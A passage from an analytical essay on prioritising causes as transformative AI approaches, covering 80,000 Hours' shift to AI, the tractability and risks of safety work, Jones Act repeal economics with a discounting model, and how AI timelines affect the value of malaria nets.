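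The argument assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. This is reasonable for research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. If the answer might cost anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion to find, each doubling of the budget within that range has a similar chance of reaching it.

Problems might differ in tractability only within a limited range. A single doubling of funding would completely solve the most tractable problem possible. Funding for a problem that now receives $100 million a year could double only about twenty times before it equalled the output of the entire world economy. If that much money would be just enough to solve the problem, each doubling solves 5 per cent of it. If there is also a four in five chance that no amount of money would work, the expected figure falls to 1 per cent,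 a hundredth of the maximum.

This counts against the unfavourable guess in the earlier table, where 1 per cent more money solved only 0.001 per cent of the AI problem, or about 0.07 per cent for each doubling. To lower the estimate from 5 per cent for each doubling to 0.07 per cent, one would have to think there was only about a one in seventy chance that money could solve the problem at all. Some people who work on AI safety are that pessimistic, but most are not.

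However, AI may not fit these assumptions. The extra effort has to come before transformative AI does, and by McAleese's figures the workforce took three years to double about one and a half times. Partial success may be worth little if one badly designed system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Extra effort also has to address the real obstacle, and more researchers may not persuade rival companies to slow down. In its strategy, 80,000 Hours calls the problem tractable because laws, norms and institutions for AI are still forming, but the Baruch Plan failed while institutions for atomic energy were still forming too.

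### Work that makes things worse

Kwa's range also leaves out work that does harm. Safety work can speed up AI, and it has probably done so already. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence how it handled safety. OpenAI then started the commercial race with ChatGPT. Safety researchers also helped develop the method that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers so that it favours the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, argued in 2023 that the method had brought powerful AI forward only slightly and that the research was still worth doing. Others in the field think it did serious damage.

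Careers advice carries the same risk. 80,000 Hours says that people who work at AI companies can do "a large amount of accidental harm", yet it has long sent people to work at them. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, urged it to remove OpenAI from its job board, but it kept listing OpenAI jobs that it thought would help with safety or security. Williams (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, which argues that effective altruists are now too closely tied to AI companies to restrain them, and that too many effective altruists are willing to let AI take over the future.

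A risk of harm sharply lowers expected tractability. A project with a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm does, on average, a fifth as much good as one that is sure to help. At 51 to 49, it does a fiftieth as much. If the sure project would solve 5 per cent of the problem with each doubling, the 51 to 49 project would solve 0.1 per cent, almost as little as in the unfavourable row of the table. Someone who thinks AI safety is hard can therefore still rank it first because of its scale, but someone who can't tell whether a particular project helps or harms has much less reason to, however large the stakes.

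Some of the work is easier to judge. A team that tests AI systems for an outside body is less likely to speed them up than a team that makes them more useful. People can also work on slowing AI down, an idea that has gained support. In 2023 Wiblin declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause, but by July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the costs. By then, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had called for an international effort to develop ways of managing the pace of AI development. A badly designed slowdown could still give the lead to less careful developers.

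### Objections to the decision

Readers of the March 2025 announcement objected mostly on other grounds. One asked what would happen to the charity's reputation if AI levelled off at something impressive but not transformative. Someone who had retrained for an emergency that never came would be slow to trust the charity's advice again. A staff member accepted that this might happen but said slow progress would probably be better for the world, even if it was worse for 80,000 Hours.

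AI has not levelled off, so this looks less worrying than it did. But the wider movement's reputation has suffered in another way. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complains that the movement paid for mosquito nets and cheaper housing but is now known for saying that AI will kill everyone, which many of its members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe. A student who cares about global health may now conclude that effective altruism has nothing to offer.

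Another reader wanted 80,000 Hours to set up a sister organisation for AI and keep at least a small version of its careers service for many causes. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building that service, and a new group could not quickly match its audience or its place in search results. The reader added that if transformative AI really was five years away, the world also needed people who had spent their careers on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecasts.

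Staff at 80,000 Hours mostly agreed about nuclear weapons and pandemics, and said that work on them counted as relevant to AI. They pointed to other groups, such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, that could advise people on other causes. The movement can stay diverse while one organisation specialises, but only if others cover the causes it leaves. Staff conceded that those causes would now be more neglected, which by their own method makes an additional adviser on them more valuable.

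The commenter untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours for a public condition under which it would return to its broader focus, such as AI investment falling below a stated sum or models failing a stated test by 2030. The staff had already said they planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but that their threshold for changing it would be reasonably high. The May 2026 strategy says their work would change if they no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but does not say what would convince them of that.

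Given what the industry is spending, neither suggested condition would have come close to being met so far. But both would detect only a slowdown in AI, and the case for the decision could collapse even if progress continued. The field might become so crowded that one more recruit made little difference, or the people 80,000 Hours sent to AI companies might turn out to be mainly helping them go faster. A useful condition would cover those possibilities too.

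### When the forecasts moved

The forecasts behind the decision began to change soon after the announcement. At the start of 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031. By January 2026, the date had moved to November 2033, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). Companies had trained new "reasoning" models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly did not. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving the models longer to think, which costs money with every question and which companies could not keep increasing at the same rate.

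Forecasts then began to shorten. Wiblin has called his January explanation possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever published. From December 2025, programmers found they could leave new AI agents to finish substantial projects alone. AI companies' income rose faster than almost anyone had expected, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its own research. New evidence also suggested that the extra thinking time was affordable, because on one set of tasks AI cost about 3 per cent as much as a human. By July Wiblin had brought his own forecast forward by about a year, although he still thought AGI might take until the mid-2030s, partly because AI was still bad at jobs such as running a shop. Some forecasts have shortened much further since then.

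Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' statement said that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030. It now says "within the next decade", and a footnote explains that staff think arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely than arrival before 2030. The organisation adopted this later date just as other people were starting to predict earlier ones.

80,000 Hours was probably right not to change its plans with each swing in AGI forecasts. Doing so would have meant hiring AI specialists in early 2025, regretting it by the autumn and advertising for them again the following spring. Keeping its plans steady made particular sense because it had ranked AI first in 2016, when most people thought AGI was much further away. The expected date affects how urgent the work is, but was never the whole reason for the ranking.

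Individuals have more reason to care about when AGI arrives. Someone who began three years of retraining in early 2025 would get about three and a half years of useful work before AGI if it arrived in July 2031, and nearly six if it arrived in November 2033. If it arrived in 2027, they would still be studying. When forecasts can move by two years in either direction within twelve months, training is a safer choice if it becomes useful early or would also be useful in another field.

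### Whether fear of AI crowds out other concerns

Decisions like this one would do more harm than they appear to if worrying about AI made people care less about everything else. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested critics' frequent claim that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. In three online survey experiments, a total of 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

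This is good evidence against the critics' simplest claim, but it is narrow. The experiments measured how reading a few headlines affected the concern people reported in a survey, not how months of news coverage affect donations or careers. They also compared one worry about AI with another, so they did not test whether fear of AI makes people care less about malaria.

Scott Alexander's 2021 Astral Codex Ten essay, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, suggests that worrying about one problem probably doesn't make people worry less about others. He points out that nobody tells people to stop worrying about nuclear war because there is a civil war in Ethiopia. In his view, worrying about one problem often makes people worry more about closely related ones, as when publicity about police violence makes people more willing to believe that the police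 fake evidence, but it hardly affects worry about unrelated ones. Giving money to one cause takes it from another only when the same donor would otherwise have given it to the other cause. Alexander thought that donors who stopped funding work on superintelligence would turn to pandemics or nuclear war before unemployment.

Events since then mostly fit this view. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI followed months of publicity about extinction, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Two days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mainly on AI's present harms.

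Effective altruism is a harder case, because the same donors and graduates choose between malaria and AI. Even there, funding for global health has risen. In January 2026, Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of AI safety, announced $175 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save lives (*EA organization updates January 2026*). By August it had raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion (*EA Organisation Updates thread*, 2026). Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can know whether it would have given more if AI had seemed less urgent.

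80,000 Hours had a web team of six at the end of 2025, and every article they wrote about AI took time they could have spent writing about something else.

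## Repealing the Jones Act: reforms whose benefits build up over decades

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter mostly about AI, which he fears could kill everyone. In 2022 he also founded Balsa Research, a small think tank whose first big project is to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that restricts which ships may carry goods between American ports. He wrote in late 2023 that people should keep looking for ways to build a saner world even while AI was taking up so much attention.

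Most of the gain from repeal would come slowly, as companies bought cheaper ships and moved cargo off the roads. Repeal is therefore a difficult example for anyone who thinks ordinary reforms still matter, because an early AI transition could arrive before most of the benefits do.

### What the law costs

The Jones Act lets a ship carry cargo from one American port to another only if Americans built it, own it and crew it. Congress passed it to sustain the shipping industry and have merchant ships ready for war, as the lawyer Jeffrey Lewis (2026) explains in *The Jones Act Waiver of 2026*.

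After a century of protection under the Jones Act, the United States has a small merchant fleet and little commercial shipbuilding. American shipyards charge four or five times as much as foreign ones, so shipping companies order very few ships. According to Econofact, the number of ships eligible to work under the law fell from 181 in 2000 to 93 in 2019. None of them can carry liquefied natural gas in bulk, so Texas has shipped its gas to Europe while New England bought gas from abroad. Some Hawaiian ranchers fly their cattle to California. The law may not be the only cause of the shipyards' problems, as they have struggled to compete since ships stopped being built of wood in the nineteenth century.

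The most careful estimate of the Jones Act's cost covers only oil products. *Impacts of the Jones Act on US Petroleum Markets* (Kellogg and Sweeney, 2025) uses Gulf and East Coast prices from 2018 and 2019 to model the market without the law, assuming traders would have shipped fuel whenever the price difference exceeded the cost of the voyage. Petrol on the East Coast would have been 63 cents a barrel cheaper, or about 1.5 cents a gallon. Consumers would have gained $769 million a year and producers would have lost $367 million, a net gain of about $400 million.

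Estimates for the whole economy are far higher and much less reliable. The OECD's *Local content requirements and their economic effect on shipbuilding* simulated repeal and found large long-term benefits after some initial losses in shipbuilding. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank that wants repeal, cites the highest estimate from that work, $135 billion of extra output, which assumes that freight rates fall by half. But all goods now shipped by water within the United States are worth only about $180 billion a year. A gain equal to three quarters of that value would be possible only if repeal created a very large amount of new trade.

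Mowshowitz has guessed that repeal would be worth $750 billion a year or more, about 3 per cent of American output. He started from an industry study that credits the law with $150 billion of economic activity, and multiplied that figure by the five- to tenfold increase in water freight he expects after repeal. He had already rightly ridiculed the study for counting all the commerce that ships carry as a benefit of the law. Multiplying its total repeats the mistake, because most of the people and money involved would otherwise be usefully employed elsewhere.

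A reasonable working estimate of the benefit is $1 billion a year. This is two and a half times the estimate for oil products, which leaves some room for other cargo, but the true benefit could easily be several times larger.

### The law in late 2026

The longest waiver in the Jones Act's history has recently given the United States a partial trial of repeal. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Seventeen days after the attack, the Trump administration waived the law for oil and hundreds of other goods. It has since extended the waiver three times, most recently until 14 February 2027, as Schuler (2026) reports in *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days*.

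The waiver terms have been much stricter since August. Companies have to apply for each voyage, and officials check whether an American ship could make it instead. The government granted about 300 waivers under the earlier terms and only about 48 between August and mid-November, according to MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026).

The early months showed that the law had been suppressing trade. In the first 50 days, foreign tankers carried about 1.59 million barrels of fuel, excluding renewable diesel, from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast. That was roughly four times as much as was shipped by water on that route in all of 2025, according to the Cato Institute's *Jones Act Waiver Tracker*. Puerto Rico used to buy its propane from countries such as Nigeria and Chile because no eligible ship could bring it from the Gulf Coast. In 160 days, it bought more than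 twice as much propane from the mainland as it had in the previous twenty years.

The savings were modest, however. The American Action Forum's *The Jones Act Petroleum Waiver* (2026) put them at $100 million to $110 million between March and November, with almost no effect on the price of petrol. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that shipments held steady until November, but the government tightened the waiver's terms in August. But the waiver is a poor test of what repeal would do in the long run, because companies don't build port terminals or order ships based on a 90-day permit.

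Congress has not changed the law itself, which has strong defenders in both parties. In June a letter from the Office of Rep. Carbajal (2026), a California Democrat, called the waiver "unprecedented and unjustified". At the end of that month 52 House Republicans, including the Speaker, asked the president to let it lapse, according to Argus' *Republicans urge Trump to restore Jones Act* (2026). The law also survived a court challenge in January, when a federal judge dismissed a Hawaiian rum company's claim that it is unconstitutional, according to Winston & Strawn's *MaritimeFedWatch*.

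The shipping industry argues that repeated waivers scare off investors. The Maritime Executive's *Study* describes a report by the consultancy PwC for an industry body. The report found that a long waiver could cost American shipyards up to $2.6 billion in orders. So far there is little sign that the waiver has hurt ships already at work. Balsa Research found that the foreign voyages made no difference to the American fleet's movements during the waiver. The effect on future orders is harder to observe, and the industry may be right about it.

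### Why Balsa works on shipping

Mowshowitz considered having Balsa work on AI policy. He decided that several good organisations were already promoting the measures he wanted, such as government monitoring of the largest data centres, and that it was better to support them than to start another. This argument from neglectedness has probably become stronger since 2023, as more people and money have moved into AI policy. He still spends nearly all his own working time on AI. Balsa had one full-time employee in 2025, Jennifer Chen, so its existence is better evidence of where one extra person can be useful than of which problem is bigger.

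He also thinks repeal is worth having for its own sake. Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the group looks for large gains with few real losers, whom the government could compensate. It admits that the effort will probably fail. The claim about losers is too optimistic, at least for oil. Kellogg and Sweeney found that East Coast suppliers would lose $573 million a year and Gulf Coast consumers $127 million. The winners would gain more than that, but the losses are large and would fall on people outside the shipyards and shipping companies that Balsa mainly hopes to win over.

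Balsa does not lobby. Balsa Research's *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act* says it is "only a matter of time" before outside pressures end the law. Balsa is therefore paying for academic studies and plans to draft a bill, so that politicians will have something sound to use when the time comes. Balsa Research's *Publications* include an index of Jones Act ships and a study of where they go. Other campaigners have begun to use the work. A brief by Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative group, cites Balsa for the tiny American share of world shipbuilding.

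Balsa's clearest success so far was helping to stop a proposed rule that would have made matters worse. In early 2025 the US Trade Representative proposed requiring American-built ships to carry a fifth of the country's seaborne exports. Chen calculated that the existing ships could carry about 2 per cent. She found hardly anyone else who had told the government this, because most companies were focused on opposing new port fees in the same proposal. She testified at a hearing in March, and the Trade Representative then dropped the requirement for everything except liquefied natural gas. Chen puts Balsa's share of the credit at 1 to 3 per cent. With hundreds of billions of dollars of exports at stake, that would be an excellent return on a few weeks of one person's work, although officials might have noticed the problem in time without her.

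Mowshowitz also hopes that a country that fixes obvious mistakes will learn that it can do sensible things, and will be better prepared for AI. There is some precedent for one successful reform leading to another. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and railways and road haulage two years later. But the Jones Act survived, even though shipping has far more in common with road haulage than AI has with either. Chen's testimony seems a better model for how Balsa might help. People who can read a proposal closely and explain to officials why it will not work would be useful in AI policy too, whether or not Congress repeals the Jones Act.

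### Compounding, and broad against targeted work

The economist Tyler Cowen made the general case for patient reform in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. He argues that a society should protect human rights and otherwise prioritize sustainable economic growth, because small differences in growth rates lead to enormous differences in wealth over time. He points out that if the American economy had grown by one percentage point a year less between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. He also thinks people's wellbeing should not count for less just because they live later.

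This suggests an objection to ranking ordinary reforms below AI. Judging a reform by its first few years leaves out nearly all of its value, because a better-run country gets richer, a richer country can afford more research, and the gains accumulate for generations. On this view, a reformer who quits because AI seems more urgent gives up those later gains, which are the most valuable part of the work.

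Repealing the Jones Act is an imperfect fit for this argument. Cowen's calculation is about a lasting increase in the growth rate, but cheaper shipping would more likely make the country slightly richer once, and the gain would then grow only as fast as the economy. A benefit of $1 billion is about 0.003 per cent of American output. Repeal might also raise the growth rate a little by making new industries possible, but nobody has shown that it would.

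Effective altruists had a related debate in 2013 and 2014. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that the most important effects of what people do now are probably those on the very distant future. He distinguished between targeted attempts to improve that future, such as reducing one risk, and broad ones, such as improving education, science or government. Karnofsky, who then ran GiveWell, was quite sympathetic to broad work. He thought making people richer and more capable had a long record of leading to further improvements, including many that no donor had planned. He was not convinced that the size of the future made targeted work on catastrophes the obvious priority.

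Broad work has an advantage when nobody knows what is coming. A person in 1800 who wanted to help the twenty-first century would have done better to teach children to read than to guess at its dangers. But this advantage shrinks once people can identify a particular danger, and it shrinks further if the danger is close, because broad improvements take time to spread. Karnofsky later shifted his own priorities towards AI. People who still prefer broad work have to show either that its benefits will survive the AI transition or that it will make the transition go better.

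### What a reform is worth if the world may change

A simple model can be used to estimate how much a reform's value depends on whether its benefits survive transformative AI. Suppose a reform produces a benefit b in its first year, and the benefit grows at a rate g. The discount rate r is how much less a dollar counts next year than today. Each year, if transformative AI has not yet arrived, it has a probability h of arriving. Once it arrives, each year's benefit is k times what it would otherwise have been, where the carry-over factor k is 0 if AI wipes out the benefit and 1 if AI leaves it unchanged.

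Before the transition, the reform's benefit grows at rate g, but discounting reduces its value at rate r, and the chance that the transition has already happened reduces it at rate h. Adding up all the years gives an expected present value of b/(r + h − g).

Now add the years afterwards. If the transition comes in a year when the benefit is $1 billion, everything after it is worth k × $1 billion/(r − g) at that point. Since the chance of this is h in each year, the later benefits add k·h/(r − g) for every dollar of value before the transition. So the whole reform is worth

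b/(r + h − g) × (1 + k·h/(r − g))

as long as r is greater than g.

A reform whose benefit starts at $1 billion a year and grows by 2 per cent annually is worth $50 billion at a 4 per cent discount rate if transformative AI never comes. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, there are even odds that it arrives within about three and a half years. The reform is then worth $4.5 billion if none of the benefit carries over after AI arrives, $9.1 billion if a tenth does, and the full $50 billion if all of it does. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the right value of h (the yearly chance) or k (the share that carries over). The table adds two other values of h, which roughly match median forecasts of 2050 and late 2027.

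| Yearly chance of transformative AI | Even odds of arrival within | Value if k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| 3% | 23 years | $20bn | $23bn | $35bn | $50bn |
| 20% | 3.5 years | $4.5bn | $9.1bn | $27bn | $50bn |
| 70% | 1 year | $1.4bn | $6.3bn | $26bn | $50bn |

The date of the transition makes no difference to the reform's value if all the benefit carries over. If none does, the value depends almost entirely on the date, and moving from the slow forecast to the fast one cuts it by more than 90 per cent.

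In the model, growth in the benefit accounts for $25 billion of the reform's $50 billion value without transformative AI. With a 20 per cent yearly chance of transformative AI and no carry-over, a reform whose benefit did not grow would be worth $4.2 billion, and growth adds only $0.3 billion because the benefits end before they have had time to compound.

Cowen's objection works only if the reform's benefits carry over after transformative AI arrives, which people who expect AI to change everything deny. Without transformative AI, the value of the reform rises without limit as r falls towards g. But with a 20 per cent yearly chance of transformative AI and no carry-over, the value can never exceed $5 billion, however little one discounts the welfare of later generations.

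They would have to deny it with great confidence, though, because k is an average over all possible outcomes. Even a one-in-ten chance that AI leaves the benefits intact makes k at least 0.1, which doubles the value of the reform when the yearly chance is 20 per cent.

For the Jones Act, k could well be low, because the Act's main cost is that American ships are expensive to build and crew, and robots might do both jobs cheaply in any country. But k could also be high, because an economy rapidly building power stations and data centres would have far more heavy cargo to move, and a law that kept this cargo off ships could do more harm than it does now. There are better reasons to think that k is above 1 for some other reforms, such as faster clinical trials or stronger courts.

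The model leaves out any effect of repeal on the transition itself. Mowshowitz hopes for such an effect, and Beckstead's broad work was partly meant to achieve one. Even a tiny effect might matter. If a good transition is worth just one year of American output, or about $30 trillion, raising its probability by 0.01 percentage points is worth $3 billion, nearly as much as all the benefits of repeal before the transition. But nobody can measure an effect so small, or be sure that repealing a shipping law would have it. People who work directly on AI can make the same calculation, usually with a more convincing explanation of how their work would help.

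### Whether Congress would repeal it in time

All these figures are for a repeal that happens today. The Jones Act has lasted for 106 years, which suggests that the yearly chance of repeal is about 1 per cent. If the yearly chance of transformative AI is 20 per cent, the chance that repeal comes first is only about one in twenty-one. John Arnold, a billionaire who funds a lot of policy research, favours repeal but has said that he would rather work on other issues because the unions oppose it so firmly.

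A campaign can still be worth its cost at those odds. If it doubled the yearly chance of repeal to 2 per cent, it would do about $180 million of good before the transition, even if nothing carried over. A one-person think tank is unlikely to achieve that, but a hundredth of that effect would be worth $1.8 million, enough to pay a very small staff for several years. So Balsa can be a sensible use of money even if timelines are short and nothing carries over. But Balsa's website overstates the return when it describes campaigns costing millions that "can unlock trillions", because at $1 billion a year, repeal would not be worth a trillion dollars even if AI never arrived.

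Balsa itself thinks the law will collapse sooner or later. If that is right, a campaign only brings repeal forward, and should claim credit only for the benefits in the years in between. This makes the campaign worth much less, but it also makes AI much less of a threat to that worth, because the distant benefits that AI might wipe out would have come without the campaign. Bringing repeal forward by five years would be worth $4.8 billion without transformative AI, and $3 billion with a 20 per cent yearly chance of it and no carry-over.

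Mowshowitz proposes buying off the law's defenders, which a short deadline would also make harder. Estimates of the fleet's value range from about $5 billion to $30 billion. Paying even the higher price would be worthwhile for a reform worth $50 billion, but not for one worth $4.5 billion. Shipowners would also lose less from repeal, since AI might end their protected business anyway, but those who do not believe the forecasts would still ask for the full price.

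Large institutions can sometimes change even within such deadlines. Some people doubt this. In a 2022 online discussion about whether humanity could become competent enough to survive AI, one commenter found it hard to imagine large institutions changing in less than three years, even with AI's help. But Britain passed the law creating its National Health Service in 1946 and opened the service less than two years later. In March 2026, seventeen days into a war, the US government issued a waiver that loosened the Jones Act more than economists had managed to in a century. A crisis made both changes possible, however, and the waiver will end in February unless the government renews it. Campaigners can prepare for a crisis, as Balsa is doing, but they can't control when one happens.

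The software entrepreneur Sahil Lavingia thinks AI will make reform possible without a crisis. In Every's *After automation* (2026), he describes his work at the US tax agency on a database that holds every American's tax records. It has run since 1962 on millions of lines of code that few programmers can still read. Lavingia argues that the agency kept it only because no human team could replace it, and that one person with AI agents now can. He expects the same to happen to universities, public transport and permit offices.

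He may well be right about the database, although his team has not finished replacing it. The main obstacle there was an enormous amount of tedious work, which AI is good at. AI could help Balsa in the same way, by letting one researcher do the work of several. But a bill to repeal the Jones Act could fit on a page, and people have been able to write one since 1920. The bill lacks votes, and the shipping companies will also be able to use AI to oppose it.

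AI might eventually weaken opposition to repeal by making American shipyards as cheap as Korean ones. The yards would then have no reason to defend the law, but repealing it would no longer save much money.

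## Malaria nets and foreign aid: benefits that arrive within a few years

A malaria net wears out in about two years, which leaves little time for AI to make it obsolete. Repealing the Jones Act, by comparison, would pay off over decades. The approach of transformative AI therefore does little to reduce the value of nets. If donors should still fund AI work over nets, the main reason must be that AI work does more good.

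### How a net saves a life

The mosquitoes that carry malaria mostly bite at night. An insecticide-treated net over a bed keeps them out and repels or kills those that land on it. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, and about 70 per cent of them are African children under five.

In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation to buy nets for the Democratic Republic of Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the grant will help deliver 92 million nets between 2027 and 2029, half of which would not otherwise have been supplied, and prevent about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death prevented, or one death prevented for every 700 extra nets.

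An older calculation for Uganda, in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), shows how such figures are derived. In it, $1 million puts about 45,000 more young children under nets. Each net protects for about two years, so the money buys some 90,000 child-years of protection. Malaria and the illnesses it worsens would kill 0.64 per cent of unprotected children each year. Nets cut that by 51 per cent, which prevents about 290 deaths at $3,400 each. The chance that another funder would have paid anyway raises the cost to about $5,000 per death prevented.

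For the Congolese grant, GiveWell also checked whether past campaigns had worked. Provinces hand out nets at different times, so its researchers compared nearby households on either side of a provincial border when only one side had recently received nets. The side with new nets had fewer infections and child deaths. The researchers are less sure how many children malaria kills. They attribute 56 per cent of child deaths in the areas concerned to malaria, while a study of tissue samples in Sierra Leone found it in about 43 per cent of deaths. If the lower share applied in Congo, each life saved would cost about $5,400.

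Nets wear out faster in Congo than in most countries. More than 80 per cent of babies there slept under a net in the months after a campaign, but only about half did after two years and a fifth after three. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* puts a net's useful life there at 18 to 24 months.

### What a deadline takes away

The model used for the Jones Act can be applied to a net by counting only two years of benefits. With a 20 per cent yearly chance of transformative AI and a 4 per cent discount rate, a net hung today loses about 17 per cent of its value, even if its protection becomes worthless on the day AI arrives. The Congolese nets lose more because families will not get them until 2027 at the earliest. If a typical net is hung 18 months from now, the loss is 39 per cent. The table also includes the Jones Act example for comparison, with the same discount rate, a benefit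 that grows by 2 per cent a year and no carry-over.

| Yearly chance of transformative AI | Loss for a net hung today | Loss for a net hung in 18 months | Loss for a lasting reform whose benefit grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 20% | 17% | 39% | 91% |
| 70% | 46% | 81% | 97% |

These losses are probably overstated. Only a catastrophe or an instant end to malaria would make a net worthless immediately. Even if an AI designed a perfect vaccine in its first week, someone would still have to make it and get it to Congolese villages, where net campaigns have run late because the government did not have the money in time.

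More of the value of nets is at risk in the estimated gains to later earnings than in the deaths averted. Children who avoid malaria seem to earn more as adults, and GiveWell attributes 25 to 40 per cent of the benefit of nets to this. The evidence comes from two studies of past eradication campaigns, and GiveWell has already cut the estimated effect by 70 per cent because it has little confidence in them. A child protected at the age of two will earn little for another fifteen years. If transformative AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will have arrived by then.

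If all the later income were lost, nets in Uganda would fall from 15.5 times as cost-effective as handing out cash to about 10.5 times, because that income makes up 32 per cent of their benefit. The loss of protection would bring them down to about nine times, still above GiveWell's current threshold of six for funding a programme.

Transformative AI could reduce the value of deworming more than that of malaria nets, because nearly all of deworming's estimated benefit is higher income in adulthood. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, raising GiveWell's discount rate from 4 to 7 per cent would cut the cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 45 or 46 per cent.

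GiveWell's 4 per cent discount rate includes 1.7 points for people getting richer, 0.9 for benefits that compound, and 1.4 for everything that might upset the forecast. If all 1.4 points represented the annual chance of transformative AI arriving, they would imply a 50 per cent chance of arrival within about 50 years, far later than even the expert panel's median of 2050. But the rate matters much less for nets than this suggests, because GiveWell applies it to later earnings and not to deaths prevented. GiveWell has said that even a 10 per cent rate would probably not change its list of top charities.

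Specialists disagree about whether to discount health at all. GiveWell commissioned Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* in 2023. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the review's evaluators disagreed about this.

### What the funders say about AI

*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) treats AI as a tool for finding flaws in GiveWell's reports. Coefficient Giving, which funds both malaria nets and AI safety work, has named AI as a reason to spend sooner.

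Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives AI as a secondary reason for the increase. The main reason is that Coefficient expects other large donors to arrive, after which the cheapest opportunities to save lives will already be funded. If transformative AI goes well, it could also make the world so much richer that few people need this kind of charity, so a fixed pot of money should be spent faster. Coefficient calls the increase a one-off surge and warns that the expected donations depend on "some extremely volatile assets".

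Some of those donations may come from wealth created by AI companies. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, describes funders preparing for a large increase in donations after Anthropic sells shares to the public. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, complains that colleagues have done very little to prepare for AI's other effects. If that is right, AI has so far affected malaria net programs mainly by increasing their donors' wealth.

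Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* of June 2026 concedes that global health donors have mostly assumed the future will resemble the past. It offers $10 million to $30 million for work on what AI might change, at most 3 per cent of what Coefficient is giving to GiveWell's recommendations this year. That seems small for an organisation that thinks AI may be transformative within years, although it is hard to spend much more on a field that barely exists.

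Private donors have asked whether they should hurry too. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, written by a donor in February 2025, argues that both extremes favour giving now, because nobody will need the money in 2040 if superintelligence goes wonderfully, and the money will be no use if it goes terribly. A reader replied that the outcome might lie in between, with AI making labour nearly worthless and capital very valuable. A donor who invested now might then have far more to give when people needed it badly.

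The reader has a point about investing. A donor whose shares tripled could save three children in 2030 instead of one in 2027, provided that malaria was still common and nets were still cheap. But the later donation could not help the child who died of malaria in 2027, and Coefficient forecasts that saving lives will soon cost more, which makes waiting less attractive.

### The decades after the net has gone

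A malaria net protects a child for two years, but most of the benefit to the child comes later. A Congolese toddler who survives can expect to live about 60 more years, and if transformative AI arrives soon, nearly all of those years will come after it. GiveWell values preventing the death of a child under five at 116 times the value of doubling one person's spending for a year, and it doesn't adjust this figure for how AI might change the rest of the child's life.

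Tyler Cowen argued in the Taipei Times (2024) that AI should make donors care more about irreversible harms. If AI leads to medicines that let people live ten years longer, a child who escapes lead poisoning or malnutrition today has more to gain. Problems that can be fixed later matter less, since AI may halve the price of fixing them. Cowen did not discuss malaria nets, but his argument applies to them because they prevent deaths.

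Cleo Nardo turned a similar idea into a model that compares two ways of spending $5,000: saving a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria, or giving $1,000, about a year's salary, to each of five Kenyan families. Each person's benefit is the rise in the natural logarithm of their lifetime welfare, so every doubling counts equally. In the model, an ordinary life lasts 80 years at one unit of welfare a year. With probability p, superintelligence arrives in 50 years, and people then live to 1,000 and enjoy 1,000 units a year.

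Without superintelligence, saving the child raises lifetime welfare from 5 to 80, a gain of 2.77 on a logarithmic scale. With superintelligence, it raises lifetime welfare to about 950,000, a gain of 12.15. The cash doubles the lifetime welfare of ten people, for a total gain of 6.93, but this gain shrinks to almost nothing if superintelligence is about to give everyone far more. Cash therefore does better if the probability of superintelligence is below about 26 per cent, and saving the child does better if it is higher. Nardo says the numbers are made up.

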